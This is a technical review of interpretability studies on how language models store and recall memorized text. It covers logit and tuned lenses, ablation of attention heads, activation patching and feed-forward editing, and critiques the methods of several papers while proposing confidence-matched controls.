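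The logit lens result is more informative than the probe result. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) points out that a successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract the answer, whereas the logit lens uses directions that the model itself decodes later. The paper found a similar conflict when the wrong answers were in the prompt instead of the training data. After examples with false labels, middle layers gave more accurate answers than the final layer.

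Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a related effect in image classifiers trained on partly random labels. They represented each class by the main directions in which its training images varied at a given layer, then assigned new images to the class whose directions fitted best. In nearly every case, this method classified new images more accurately at one or more layers than the network's own output did. Even after memorizing false labels, the networks retained some ability to classify images that their output did not reflect. Because the test used new images, it does not show that the networks still computed the true class of the images they had memorized.

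### Memory that depends on the rule

A model could compute the right answer but still output a wrong one retrieved by a separate route. To test this, Du and colleagues removed information about the intermediate person, such as Adam's mentor Drew, from the hidden states. A model that had simply memorized an answer to the whole question would not need this information. Yet removing it substantially lowered the probability of the memorized wrong answers, especially at the third layer, though it harmed correct answers on new questions more.

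The size of this effect is uncertain because the method could delete much more of the state than the random comparison did. In each of three rounds, it trains a probe to identify which of 20 people the state represents and deletes the directions the probe uses, which could remove up to 60 of the state's 256 dimensions in total. The random comparison deleted only one direction. Deleting the same number of random directions as the method would show how much of the damage came from losing information about the intermediate person and how much from losing so much of the state.

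Two further experiments support the view that recalling memorized answers depends on the computation used for new questions. The researchers found that the connections each model needed for memorized answers overlapped heavily with those it needed for new questions. They also found that disabling attention heads that collected the names and relations in a question badly damaged answers to new questions but affected memorized answers less, possibly because the model used many parts of the question to recall an answer and could do so without one of them.

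In the addition model, the memorized answer to 3536 + 4028 was 6108 instead of 7564. The most influential feed-forward unit for this sum had an activation of 2.07 before the model learned the wrong answer and 0.18 afterwards, but its behavior on most other sums changed little. When the researchers restored the upper layers' activations from before memorization, the model lost much of its ability to reproduce wrong answers but still solved new sums. In the lower layers, even using activations from a different sum did only mild damage, so this model did not store its wrong answers there.

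The memorized answers were also easy to override. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model usually completed the correct sum, even though it had been trained only on a wrong answer to that problem.

In these models, the memorized answer appears after at least part of the ordinary calculation and seems to depend on some of it. Du and colleagues found the same order across layers in a model with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture that they trained from scratch on the addition task.

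This conflicts with the idiom results less than it might seem to. The addition model saw each wrong answer roughly 600 times and had already learned a rule that gave a different answer, so its memorized answers may appear late because they have to override the rule. An idiom conflicts with much weaker expectations, since milk is one of the things that can be spilt. If idioms followed the same order, "wine" or "water" should rank above "milk" in the middle layers, and "milk" should overtake them later. Haviv and colleagues' published curves track only the word the model finally chose, but the same readout could track the alternatives.

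## Passages reproduced word for word

Reproducing a passage, unlike completing an idiom, takes dozens of correct tokens in a row, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. In their comparison of twenty models, Chen and colleagues studied such passages by applying the logit lens, adding noise and removing attention heads. They suggest that early layers prepare a memorized continuation and late layers give its tokens high probabilities, much like the two phases that Haviv and colleagues found in idioms. However, much of the difference between the layer-by-layer curves for memorized and other text could come from how Chen and colleagues sorted the passages.

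### Twenty models with known training data

The study covers six model families with public training data. Their models range from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. The last column shows how much of the text memorized by each family's largest model came from sources the researchers class as structured, such as code.

| Family | Models | Structured share of memorized text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | six, 160M to 12B | 74% |
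| OLMo 1 | 1B and 7B | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B | 40% |
| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | 44% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B, 7B and 13B | 59% |
| StarCoder | 1B, 3B and 7B | trained only on code |

For each model, the researchers sampled 300,000 sequences from every domain (a source such as GitHub or Wikipedia). In the 32-token test, a passage counted as memorized if all 32 continuation tokens matched and as unmemorized if none did. Most passages scored low, but there was a sharp spike at a perfect score.

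Larger models memorized more than smaller ones in the same family. Memorization rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and OLMo 1 had the lowest. A more capable model did not necessarily memorize a larger share of its text. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which the researchers attribute to its larger training set.

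The structured category is rough. For Pythia, it includes patents and the proceedings of the European Parliament, while a collection of mathematics problems counts as free text. But code and other repetitive formats clearly make up much of what these models memorize. Memorized passages also tended to contain more frequent tokens than unmemorized ones. Both differences matter for the layerwise comparison, because frequent tokens and function words tend to reach the top of a readout in earlier layers. Chen and colleagues do not report matching the two groups by domain or token frequency.

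### A late rise with or without memorization

For its method of decoding the middle layers, the paper cites Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens. But the paper's formula doesn't include the tuned lens's trained translator, so the readout is the logit lens.

For both memorized and unmemorized text, token probabilities rose slowly in the early layers and sharply in the later ones. In the later layers, memorized tokens often had probabilities more than 0.5 higher than unmemorized tokens, and they became highly predictable well before the last layer. Chen and colleagues attribute the late rise mainly to how models produce any output, rather than to memorization, because it appears in both kinds of text.

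The paper doesn't state which token the curves follow. In a memorized passage, the token in the training text and the token the model chooses are the same. In an unmemorized passage, they differ at all 32 positions. If the curves follow the training token through the model's own continuation, that token never ranks first in an unmemorized passage, so its final probability can't exceed one half. A large gap between the two kinds of passage would then follow from the definition of "unmemorized". This limit wouldn't always apply if the lens were run on the original text, because the correct words would precede each prediction and the model might sometimes rank the next one first.

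The curves may instead follow whatever token the model chooses. The gap then reflects the difference in the model's confidence between the two groups, and the selection still favours memorized text. If a well-calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 0.98 at every position, it has a 52% chance of getting 32 tokens right in a row. At 0.9, the chance is 3.4%. The test therefore selects passages in which the model is almost certain of every token, either because it has memorized them or because they are easy to predict.

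In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured this difference in confidence by taking the gap between the two highest logits at each generated position, so their result does not depend on which token they tracked. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the gap averaged 8.79 for memorized sequences and 2.01 for others. The top token was thus typically about 6,600 times as probable as the second most probable token in memorized sequences, compared with about 7.5 times in the rest. In the largest GPT-2, the averages were 7.68 and 2.02.

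A difference in final confidence alone can produce the whole layerwise pattern. Suppose every token starts with log-odds of −10 and moves towards its final value by an equal amount at each layer. The table compares a token that ends at a probability of 0.98 with one that ends at 0.30.

| Layers completed | Token that ends at 0.98 | Token that ends at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
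| 80% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.30 |

Both probabilities rise slowly and then quickly, and the gap passes 0.5 well before the last layer, although every layer contributes equally. The rapid rise comes from converting log-odds into probabilities. In this example, an unmemorized token that ended at a probability of 0.98 would follow the same curve as a memorized one.

The burst may also depend on the readout. A logit-lens curve can stay flat while the hidden state represents the right token in coordinates unlike the final layer's, then rise sharply once the coordinates become similar. That would happen at about the same depth for memorized and unmemorized text. In that case, a tuned lens might show the rise earlier.

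The probability can still rise abruptly under a trained lens. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applied the tuned lens to five models answering multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. In every model, the probability of the chosen answer jumped abruptly, at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong. The study calculated probabilities over the answer letters alone, so its result may not apply to recited passages.

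### A control matched for confidence

To separate these explanations, researchers would need text that the model predicts just as confidently but has not memorized. They could match each token in a memorized passage to a token with the same final probability and a similar frequency and word type, taken from an article published after the training cutoff. In both groups, they would track the model's own top token through every layer with both the logit lens and a tuned lens. The tuned lens's training text would have to exclude the memorized passages.

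If the gap disappeared after matching, final confidence or the other matched properties would explain it. If the rise appeared at much earlier layers in both groups with the tuned lens, the late burst would be largely due to the logit lens. If memorized tokens still rose at different layers from their matches, that would be evidence of a process specific to memorization.

Good matches would be hard to find for the most interesting tokens. When a model gives a token in new text a probability of 0.98, the token is often the second half of a word or a closing bracket. Few names or unusual adjectives would get a probability that high. The comparison might therefore work only for part of a passage, or only at lower levels of confidence. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also propose a comparison matched for predictability as future work.

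No published study appears to have applied a trained lens systematically to passages that a model reproduces word for word. The closest work is a single chart by Belrose and colleagues, which shows the tuned lens's predictions for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* in Pythia 12B. Once the model had processed "It was the best of times", the predictions became very confident at early layers, which Belrose and colleagues took as a sign of some memorization.

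This is suggestive, but the sentence is unusually repetitive. After a few clauses, the model can predict "it was the" by copying the pattern from the prompt. The nouns that change from clause to clause, such as "wisdom" and "foolishness", are better evidence of memorization, though a model that hadn't memorized the sentence might still predict "foolishness" as the opposite of "wisdom". The chart covers one famous sentence and includes no unmemorized sentence of the same form for comparison, so it can't be used to tell recall from copying.

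In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an untrained lens to look for signs that a model had already seen a mathematics problem in training. This is close to studying verbatim recall, because they counted a problem as contaminated if the model could reconstruct its missing text exactly. They then tracked the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 at the start of the answer across the layers. On contaminated problems, the readout tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small classifier trained on these probability curves flagged 95.6% of the contaminated problems and 5.6% of the clean ones.

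The clean problems came from newer tests, so the classifier could have learned differences between the tests instead of signs of memorization. A second experiment partly avoids this objection. He et al. trained a model further on a fixed set of problems and applied the same classifier before and after. The share of problems it flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%, while the share that the model could complete exactly rose from 17.8% to 78.5%. Exposure to the problems changed the curves, but the classifier still did not flag most of the problems. The experiment also tracked the answer's digits, not the tokens of the memorized text.

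### Adding noise and removing heads

The logit lens shows little in early layers, so the idea that those layers prepare a memorized continuation needs other evidence. Chen and colleagues looked for it by disturbing the models. In one experiment, they added random noise to the hidden states after the first layer, with a standard deviation of 10% to 50% of the states' typical size, and compared the attention heads in the noisy and clean runs.

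The two runs differed most in the early layers and became more similar in later ones, as if the model removed some of the noise. They converged less for memorized sequences than for unmemorized ones. The researchers infer that memorized text relies on more sensitive pathways and that the model probably has specific components for memorization.

Stronger noise also changed which kinds of text the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 1 reproduced. Structured text made up 51% of the passages it still reproduced under the weakest noise and 91% under the strongest. In the largest OLMo 3, the share stayed between 44% and 45%. Sensitivity to noise therefore depends on the model and the kind of text as well as on memorization.

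The weaker recovery of memorized text may also have a simpler explanation. When a model is unsure of the next word, it may favour the same common words with or without noise, so its late states are similar even if it has lost some details. Predicting a memorized token can depend on those details. Repeating the test on unmemorized text with the same final confidence would show whether memorization has any effect beyond that of confidence.

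Noise after the first layer disturbs the input to every later layer, so this test can't show where recall happens. Adding equally strong noise after different layers would be more informative. If the model still reproduced a passage with noise after layer 20 but not after layer 10, it would have completed some noise-sensitive part of the computation between those layers.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They then had the model write the memorized passage again and measured how many tokens changed. Their formula counts the tokens that stayed the same, but they describe the results as the share that changed, which fits their conclusions better.

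For each passage and each domain, they listed the 20% of heads that mattered most. They measured the overlap of two lists by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%.

| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Heads listed in over 90% of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | 0.14% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 91% | 21% | 3.12% |
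| OLMo 3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.37% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that models use mostly different heads for different domains, plus a few that are crucial to memorization itself. But they ran the test only on memorized passages. The heads that matter for memorized Java code may matter for all Java code, and a head that matters in every domain may be necessary for almost any text. Running the same test on continuations the model hasn't memorized would distinguish heads specific to memorization from those that are generally useful.

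The most important shared heads were in the early to middle layers, which the researchers take as support for early preparation. As with the feed-forward updates in the idiom study, removing a component from an early layer disturbs every layer that follows. The damage grows during generation, because one wrong token changes the context for the rest of the passage. In the smallest OLMo 1, disabling a single head in the first layer changed about 15% of the tokens on average, compared with about 5% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

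Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro compared how removing attention heads affects memorized and ordinary text. They trained on-off switches to find heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the switches removed 396 of 1,024 heads. Perplexity on separate Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 7.56 to 7.32, but the model reproduced only 2,875 of 20,000 memorized passages. Removing the same number of heads at random left the model able to reproduce 4,326 passages and raised perplexity to 18.30.

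The choice of heads thus affected ordinary prediction far more than it affected the number of passages that survived. This suggests that recall depends on many heads spread through the model. However, a passage fails the test if even one token changes, so an independent 6% chance of change per token would leave about the same share of passages intact. Removing the heads also reduced the average gap between the top two logits from 8.79 to 3.60 in memorized text, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 in other text. The model may still retain much of a passage after it stops reproducing it exactly.

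### Why later tokens of an answer emerge earlier

An average over all 32 positions can also hide differences between tokens in the same passage. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* shows how large these differences can be in answers to factual prompts, such as "New York City" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in". The paper uses the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which each correctly predicted answer token emerges. These are the results for three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers.

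| Answer token | Average layer | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 27 | 409 |
| Second | about 20 | 846 |
| Third | about 12 | 924 |

One reason is that each token rules out most alternatives for the next. After "located in", the model could continue with "New", "Manhattan", "the" or many other words. After "New", only a few names remain likely, and in a text about the Statue of Liberty, "York" is the obvious one.

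Writing a token also makes the result of late computation available to the first layer at the next position. Attention at layer 12 can read only what earlier positions computed before their own layer 12, so if the model settled on "New" at layer 27, the next position cannot retrieve that result at layer 12. But once the model has written "New", the word is part of the input, and every layer at the next position can use it. An early feed-forward block may need little more than "New" and a little information about the subject to promote "York".

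The counts in the table differ because the study did not use the same prompts at every position. It presumably supplied the correct earlier tokens, since the model got many more second and third tokens right than first ones. The later positions therefore include answers that the model could continue but not begin. For example, a model may fail to produce "Barack" and still complete "Barack" with "Obama", which is closer to finishing a familiar name than to recalling a fact. Comparing the layers only on answers that the model gets entirely right would show how much they differ for the same facts.

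The researchers also followed the tokens of wrong answers through the layers, using another language model to find where each answer ended. In two-token wrong answers, the second token still emerged in an earlier layer than the first in all four models tested. Having the beginning of a name in the context is therefore enough for later tokens to emerge early, even when the answer is wrong.

Single-token answers emerged at about layer 15 in Pythia 6.9B, much earlier than the first token of a longer answer. The researchers suggest that a model has to anticipate the rest of a longer answer before it can begin. But the difference disappeared for wrong answers, which can also have several tokens. Word frequency could also explain the difference. Tokenizers usually give common words a single token and split rare ones, so single-token answers are likely to be more common words, and common tokens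 tend to emerge earlier.

For memorized passages, the onset layer should depend on where a token falls in a word or name. The first token of an unexpected name may appear only in late layers and the remaining tokens in much earlier ones, even if the model has memorized the whole passage equally well. Plotting the onset layer separately for each position would show this, and also whether recall moves to earlier layers as more of the passage enters the context.

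### How much of the continuation one state holds

A hidden state that leads to "New" might already contain "York City", or the model might compute each word only when it reaches that word's position. A standard readout can't distinguish these possibilities because it predicts only the next token.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single hidden state contains information about later tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, and text from the Pile, its training data. In the simplest version, they trained linear maps to predict the tokens after the next one directly from a hidden state. At layer 14, the maps predicted the first of these tokens correctly about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of word pairs.

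Their best method used the model itself as the decoder. They copied the state into a run on an unrelated prompt and let the remaining layers run. The prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out whatever the state contained about later text. This method identified the token after the next one more than 48% of the time. It worked best with states from the middle of the network, whereas the next token was easiest to decode at the last layer.

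For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" after layer 25 decoded to "Back to the Future". The state may not have held the entire film title, since the researchers also gave the model the first token when it had to predict the second. After "New", a model might produce "York" even without useful information from the copied state. Counts of word pairs are a weak check on this, since GPT-J completes phrases much better than a table of counts does. A better baseline would supply the same token with a state copied from an unrelated text.

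The method was also much more accurate when the model was confident. It identified the token after the next one 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when confidence was above 90%. Confidence is usually above 90% on memorized passages, so later tokens should often be decodable from the model's states there, but the same should hold for any text the model predicts confidently. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where the model had correctly predicted the next token, and did not separate memorized text from other text.

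For named entities of several tokens, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% for the three tokens after the next one, similar to or slightly below the overall results. If hidden states stored whole names as units, the later tokens of names should have been easier to decode than those of ordinary phrases.

Later work found that the distance over which hidden states carry information about future tokens varies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared small synthetic tasks. In sentences generated from a simple grammar, the model's computation before it began writing contained less information about tokens the further ahead they were. In a path-finding task, it contained more information about the second intermediate step than about the first. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) summarizes recent studies as showing that how much of the future text can be decoded depends on the task and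 the distance.

The closest evidence on memorized passages suggests that models do not store them as complete strings. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) altered models' internal representations of the text that triggers a memorized sequence and found that some later tokens did not depend on that text. The study suggests that a model may memorize only part of a passage and fill in the rest one token at a time, using its general knowledge of language.

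If so, predictions for tokens in the same passage may develop quite differently across the layers. The model may need memory to predict "outrageous" in the line from *Hamlet*, while it could predict the "of" just before it from grammar. To test how far ahead the model recalls the passage, researchers could use the Future Lens method to copy the state before "slings", supply the intervening words and check whether "outrageous" becomes more likely than it does with a state copied from an unrelated sentence. Both cases would need the same intervening words, because the model might be able to finish the quotation from those words alone.

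## From readable at a layer to formed at a layer

When a readout first shows a word at some layer, it is tempting to conclude that the model formed the word there. Suppose a readout first shows "outrageous" after layer 20 of a model that has read "the slings and arrows of". Concluding that layer 20 formed the word requires four premises:

1. The readout adds nothing of its own, so a word it shows is already in the hidden state.
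2. A word that the readout does not show is absent from the hidden state.
3. The later layers use what the readout shows.
4. The layer where the word becomes readable is the layer that produced it.

Even a perfect readout, which neither added nor missed anything, would not establish where the model formed "outrageous" or whether it used the word. The readout would show that the state at "of" gained the word at layer 20, but an attention head in that layer might have copied it from an earlier position, where layer 12 had produced it. The model's final output might also depend on something in the state other than the word.

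### What a readout can add or miss

The logit lens has no trained parts, so it cannot have learned how the line from *Hamlet* continues, although it can favour some tokens over others. A tuned lens can learn such things because it is trained to anticipate what later layers will compute. It is therefore most likely to add information of its own in the layers before the model recalls the line, which are the layers that matter for this question.

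A word can be present at a layer even if a lens cannot read it there. GPT-2 carried "plasma" through most of its layers in a form that the logit lens could not show. Facts that researchers have edited out of a model's output can also remain decodable inside it. If an untrained readout ranks "outrageous" first after layer 20, and neither luck nor token bias explains the ranking, then the word was available by layer 20 and possibly much earlier.

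### Directions that matter to the lens and to the model

To find out whether later layers use what the tuned lens reads, Belrose and colleagues deleted parts of the hidden state. Their method, causal basis extraction, first finds the directions on which a lens depends most. To erase a direction, given by a vector v of length 1, they set the state's component along v to its average over many texts:

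erased state = h + (average of h · v − h · v) v

The influence of v on the lens is the average change that this makes to the lens's output:

influence(v) = average of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(erased state))

In the earlier toy model, the state after "crying over spilt" was (0.2, 1.5), and a translator that swapped the coordinates gave "milk" a probability of 0.92. If the second coordinate averages 0.3 over all texts, erasing it by replacing it with that average leaves (0.2, 0.3). The lens then gives "milk" a probability of 0.46, and the divergence for this prompt is about 0.49.

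The full procedure has five steps:

1. Search for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Search for the next most influential direction among those perpendicular to all the directions found so far, and repeat.
3. Sort the directions by influence, because the search does not always find the strongest first.
4. Erase each direction from the model's own hidden states at that layer, run the remaining layers and measure how much the model's output changes.
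5. Compare each direction's influence on the lens with its influence on the model.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. Belrose and colleagues found no direction that strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model. Such directions would have appeared if the lens relied on accidental features of the state that later layers ignore.

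The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This small change suggests that later layers use some information that the lens does not show.

These influences are averages over 131,072 tokens of general text. A direction that matters only after "the slings and arrows of" would have almost no average influence, even if it strongly affected that prediction. The correlation of 0.89 across directions is therefore weak evidence about any particular memorized passage.

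### Whether the two outputs move in the same way

Erasing a direction could change both outputs a lot but in different ways. The lens's prediction might change from "milk" to "wine" while the model's changes to "the". Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a measure called stimulus-response alignment. One position at a time, they replaced the state's components along the lens's ten most influential directions with those from a randomly chosen text. Values from a real text are less likely than zeros to put the model in an unnatural state.

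The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's. Let sᵢ and rᵢ be these changes for token i, each measured relative to its weighted average over the vocabulary. The weight wᵢ is the model's original probability for the token, which keeps thousands of rare tokens from dominating the result. Then

alignment = Σ wᵢsᵢrᵢ / √(Σ wᵢsᵢ² × Σ wᵢrᵢ²)

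An alignment of 1 means the two outputs moved in the same direction, and −1 means they moved in opposite directions. The measure ignores the size of the changes, so the alignment would still be 1 if the lens's log-probabilities moved ten times as far as the model's in the same pattern.

In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. A rise is expected because fewer layers remain between the altered state and the output. But it means the lens is least reliable as a guide to the model's behavior in early layers, where claims of early recall depend on it. Li and Janson's OCA lens, which keeps the later feed-forward blocks, scored higher than the tuned lens on similar measures.

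### A direction that both use before the word exists

A lens can pass both tests at a layer where the model has not yet recalled anything. In an earlier example, a coordinate recorded only the phrase "crying over spilt", and the tuned lens turned it into "milk". Suppose the lens does this at layer 10, but the model doesn't use that coordinate to retrieve the word until a feed-forward block at layer 16.

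Erasing the coordinate removes "milk" from both the lens's output and the model's. The coordinate's influence on the lens matches its influence on the model, and the two outputs move in the same direction. These tests show that the lens and the model rely on the same information, but not that the information is already the word "milk".

Disabling the block at layer 16 would distinguish the two. If the model then failed to produce "milk" although the state at layer 10 was unchanged, layer 10 did not yet hold the word in a form that the other layers could use. If the model still produced "milk", the result would be less clear, because another block might do the same work. In the idiom experiment, GPT-2 medium usually still ranked the right word first after losing most of the feed-forward output of up to three neighbouring upper layers.

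### Copying a whole state into another prompt

Activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, can test a layer without a lens. In the experiment from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* described earlier, the model switched from answering with a letter to answering "positive" or "negative" once the copied state came from a late enough layer.

The researchers also used the tuned lens to predict where this switch would happen. They defined the transition as the first layer at which the permitted answers filled the top ranks. For the multiple-choice questions, A, B, C and D had to take the first four places, and for the sentiment task, "positive" and "negative" had to take the first two. The average transition layer closely matched the switch in the largest GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. Because the copying did not involve the lens, this match is evidence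 that the lens's trajectory reflected something about the model.

The prediction failed in Llama 3 8B, where the lens placed the transition too late. "Neutral", which was not a permitted answer, stayed among the top tokens on the sentiment task. On the multiple-choice questions, a lower-case letter sometimes took one of the four places. The late placement may be due to the strict definition of the transition rather than the lens, since most of the permitted answers had reached the top ranks earlier.

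Patching copies the whole state, including whatever the lens cannot decode. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the logit lens ranked "France" first, but copying the state made the model answer "Paris". A successful copy therefore shows that the state contains enough to change the answer, but not that the model used the part the lens displayed.

The test used answers from a short list, not memorized text. A version for idioms could copy the state at "spilt" from each layer in turn into an unrelated prompt and find the first layer whose state makes the model output "milk". This would still not show which layer recalls the word, because the copied state might contain only the recognized phrase, and a later feed-forward block might add the word.

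### Lower layers in gradients and training

The remaining premise, that the layer where a word becomes readable is the layer that produced it, needs evidence beyond the readouts. Several studies have tried to locate memorized text with other methods. One uses gradients, which measure how much a passage's loss would change if a parameter changed slightly.

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, compared memorized paragraphs with others in GPT-Neo 125M, using 50 tokens as the prompt and 50 as the continuation. Gradients for memorized paragraphs were larger in the lower layers. They also found an attention head in layer 1 that attends mainly to rare tokens and is important for memorization. Rare tokens would help the model recognize a passage, since "slings" narrows down the source far more than "the" does.

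A large gradient shows that a passage is sensitive to a parameter, which is not the same as storing the passage there. Eichin and colleagues came closer to measuring storage by asking where training writes a passage. At saved checkpoints of Pythia, they simulated a training step on a batch that included the passage. The change in the passage's loss due to its own presence in the batch is

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

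Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, and alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the update. High alignment means that training on the passage moves the parameters close to the direction that best helps the model reproduce it.

In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, this alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer memorized passages, and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorized. Learning was spread through the model, but alignment and sensitivity were highest in the lower layers.

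Recitation does not always depend on the parts of the model that training changes most. The input embeddings received the largest updates, but zeroing the most influential parameters there damaged the model's predictions on other text as quickly as it ended recitation. Among the other parameters, alignment was highest in the feed-forward blocks, but most of the parameters whose removal ended recitation were in attention. In models with up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head in the lower layers was enough to end recitation.

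That head might store the passages, or it might only gather the information that identifies a passage, which the feed-forward blocks then use to recall the words. Removing the head would end recitation in either case.

### Upper layers in ablation and editing

Other experiments point to the upper layers. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled attention in one block at a time by making every position attend only to itself. Replacing the block's output with zero had made the models produce gibberish, and this method keeps the output closer to its normal range. The study covers two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models, with 15,000 highly memorized passages for each family.

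In the 24-layer GPT-Neo-1.3B, disabling attention in blocks 18 to 24 greatly reduced recitation but hardly affected the model's scores on general benchmarks. The effect on recitation was weaker in the larger Pythia models. Disabling attention in an early block almost eliminated recitation, but it also reduced benchmark accuracy to chance and made the model's text incoherent.

Menta and colleagues' results support the claim that attention in the deeper blocks matters more for recitation than for the other abilities they measured. Their conclusion that attention in those blocks is primarily responsible for memorization goes further than this. Attention in the early blocks matters for both recitation and the other abilities, so this test can't show whether the early blocks also have a special role in memorization. Their mathematical analysis gives a reason to expect more damage from early changes,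 since every later block can enlarge them.

Exact recitation is also a harsher test than the benchmarks, because one changed token is enough to fail it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of individual tokens that matched the training text also fell.

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead edited feed-forward units, changing the vector that a unit adds to the hidden state so that it no longer promotes the memorized word. With the prompt "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a", deleting one unit's contribution did not change the continuation, but editing its vector did.

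The main test used 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduces at least approximately. After at most five edits per passage, the model still reproduced 14.5% of them with greedy decoding. Across 21 outputs that also included sampling and beam search, 24.5% were recoverable. With up to 20 edits, the share recoverable across the 21 outputs fell to about 2%. Between 84% and 91% of the edits were in the final eight layers.

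That concentration is weak evidence that the passages are stored there. The method multiplies each feed-forward block's output by the unembedding matrix and selects layers where the memorized word scores high. This is close to applying the logit lens to the block's update, so the method favours layers where the word is already readable. An edit near the output can also suppress "outrageous" no matter which layers retrieved it.

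The side effects suggest that the edits acted partly on the words themselves. After up to five edits, the model lost about 19% of its correct predictions of the same words in other contexts. Hakimi and colleagues caution that suppressing a continuation does not prove the underlying information is gone. An earlier editing method, REVS, made only 48% of its edits in the final eight layers and left 32% of the passages recoverable. But on three other models, REVS suppressed more passages than the new method, so late edits are not generally more effective.

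### Triggers and the first memorized token

A passage may also have no single position where the model stores or retrieves it. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* tested this by replacing the internal state at the trigger, the part of the prompt that sets off recitation, with a state from another prompt. If the trigger's original state contained the whole continuation, every later token should depend on it. The researchers made the replacement at different layers, measured how often the model still produced each memorized token, and summarized the results in a dependency score from 0 (no causal dependence on the trigger) to 1 (strong dependence). Some tokens did not depend on the trigger.

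Starting a recitation may also require different parts of the model from continuing it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) examined this in GPT-Neo 125M. They shortened the prompts for 4,047 memorized Wikipedia passages until the model stopped reproducing the memorized text. For example, the training text has a full stop after "South Korean fencer", but with the shortened prompt the model continues with "who".

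To study how recitation starts, they paired each shortened prompt with similar text after which the model does produce the memorized token. To study how it continues, they added either the memorized token or the model's own choice to the same prompt. For example, "a Pakistani field" leads to "hockey", and "a Pakistani politician" leads to "who". They then searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that accounts for at least 85% of the difference between the members of each pair.

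The circuit for starting had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the one for continuing had 14. Disrupting the larger circuit also stopped recitation that had already started, reducing accuracy in predicting the next memorized token from 97% to about 12%. The smaller circuit reproduced only 41% of the effect on starting. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the mechanism for starting recitation can also maintain it, but that the mechanism for maintaining it cannot start it.

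The examples of continuing are a poor test of memory, because a model can predict "hockey" after "Pakistani field" without having memorized the article. The two prompts in each pair also differ only in their last token, so the 14 connections might mostly carry that token's identity. Lasy and colleagues are cautious about such a small circuit. Both circuits worked poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompts, though such replacements can disrupt a model in other ways.

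### Guessed and recalled passages

Some of the disagreement about layers may come from mixing different kinds of memorized text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) divided memorized passages into those a Pythia model could largely infer from the prompt, for instance by repeating a pattern, and those it had to recall. They trained small image-recognition networks to distinguish these two groups from each other and from unmemorized text, using only the model's attention weights, and then traced which layers' weights the networks had used.

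In the 36-layer Pythia 12B, guessed passages stood out most at layer 6, where attention linked the continuation to similar text in the prompt. Recalled passages stood out most at the last layer, where attention went mainly to the few tokens just before the current one. The middle layers were most informative about unmemorized text.

Dentan and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier findings. They found that 54% of the samples studied by Stoehr and colleagues were code, whose regular syntax makes much of it guessable. This could explain why the lower layers mattered there. The upper layers would then matter for recalled passages, which fits what Menta and colleagues found by disabling attention.

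However, the image-recognition networks are also a kind of readout. They show where attention patterns differ between groups, but don't show whether the model needs those patterns. They could miss an essential early head that recognizes memorized passages if its attention looked the same in all text. Part of the result also follows from the definitions, because a passage counts as guessed when its continuation overlaps heavily with the prompt, and attention often links repeated text.

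### Several locations for one recitation

The studies measured different things:

| Study | Measurement | Where it was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | Gradients of memorized paragraphs | Lower layers |
| Eichin and colleagues | Effect of training on a passage | Lower layers |
| Menta and colleagues | Loss of recitation with other abilities intact | Last quarter of layers in GPT-Neo-1.3B |
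| Dentan and colleagues | Distinctive attention in guessed passages | Layer 6 of 36 |
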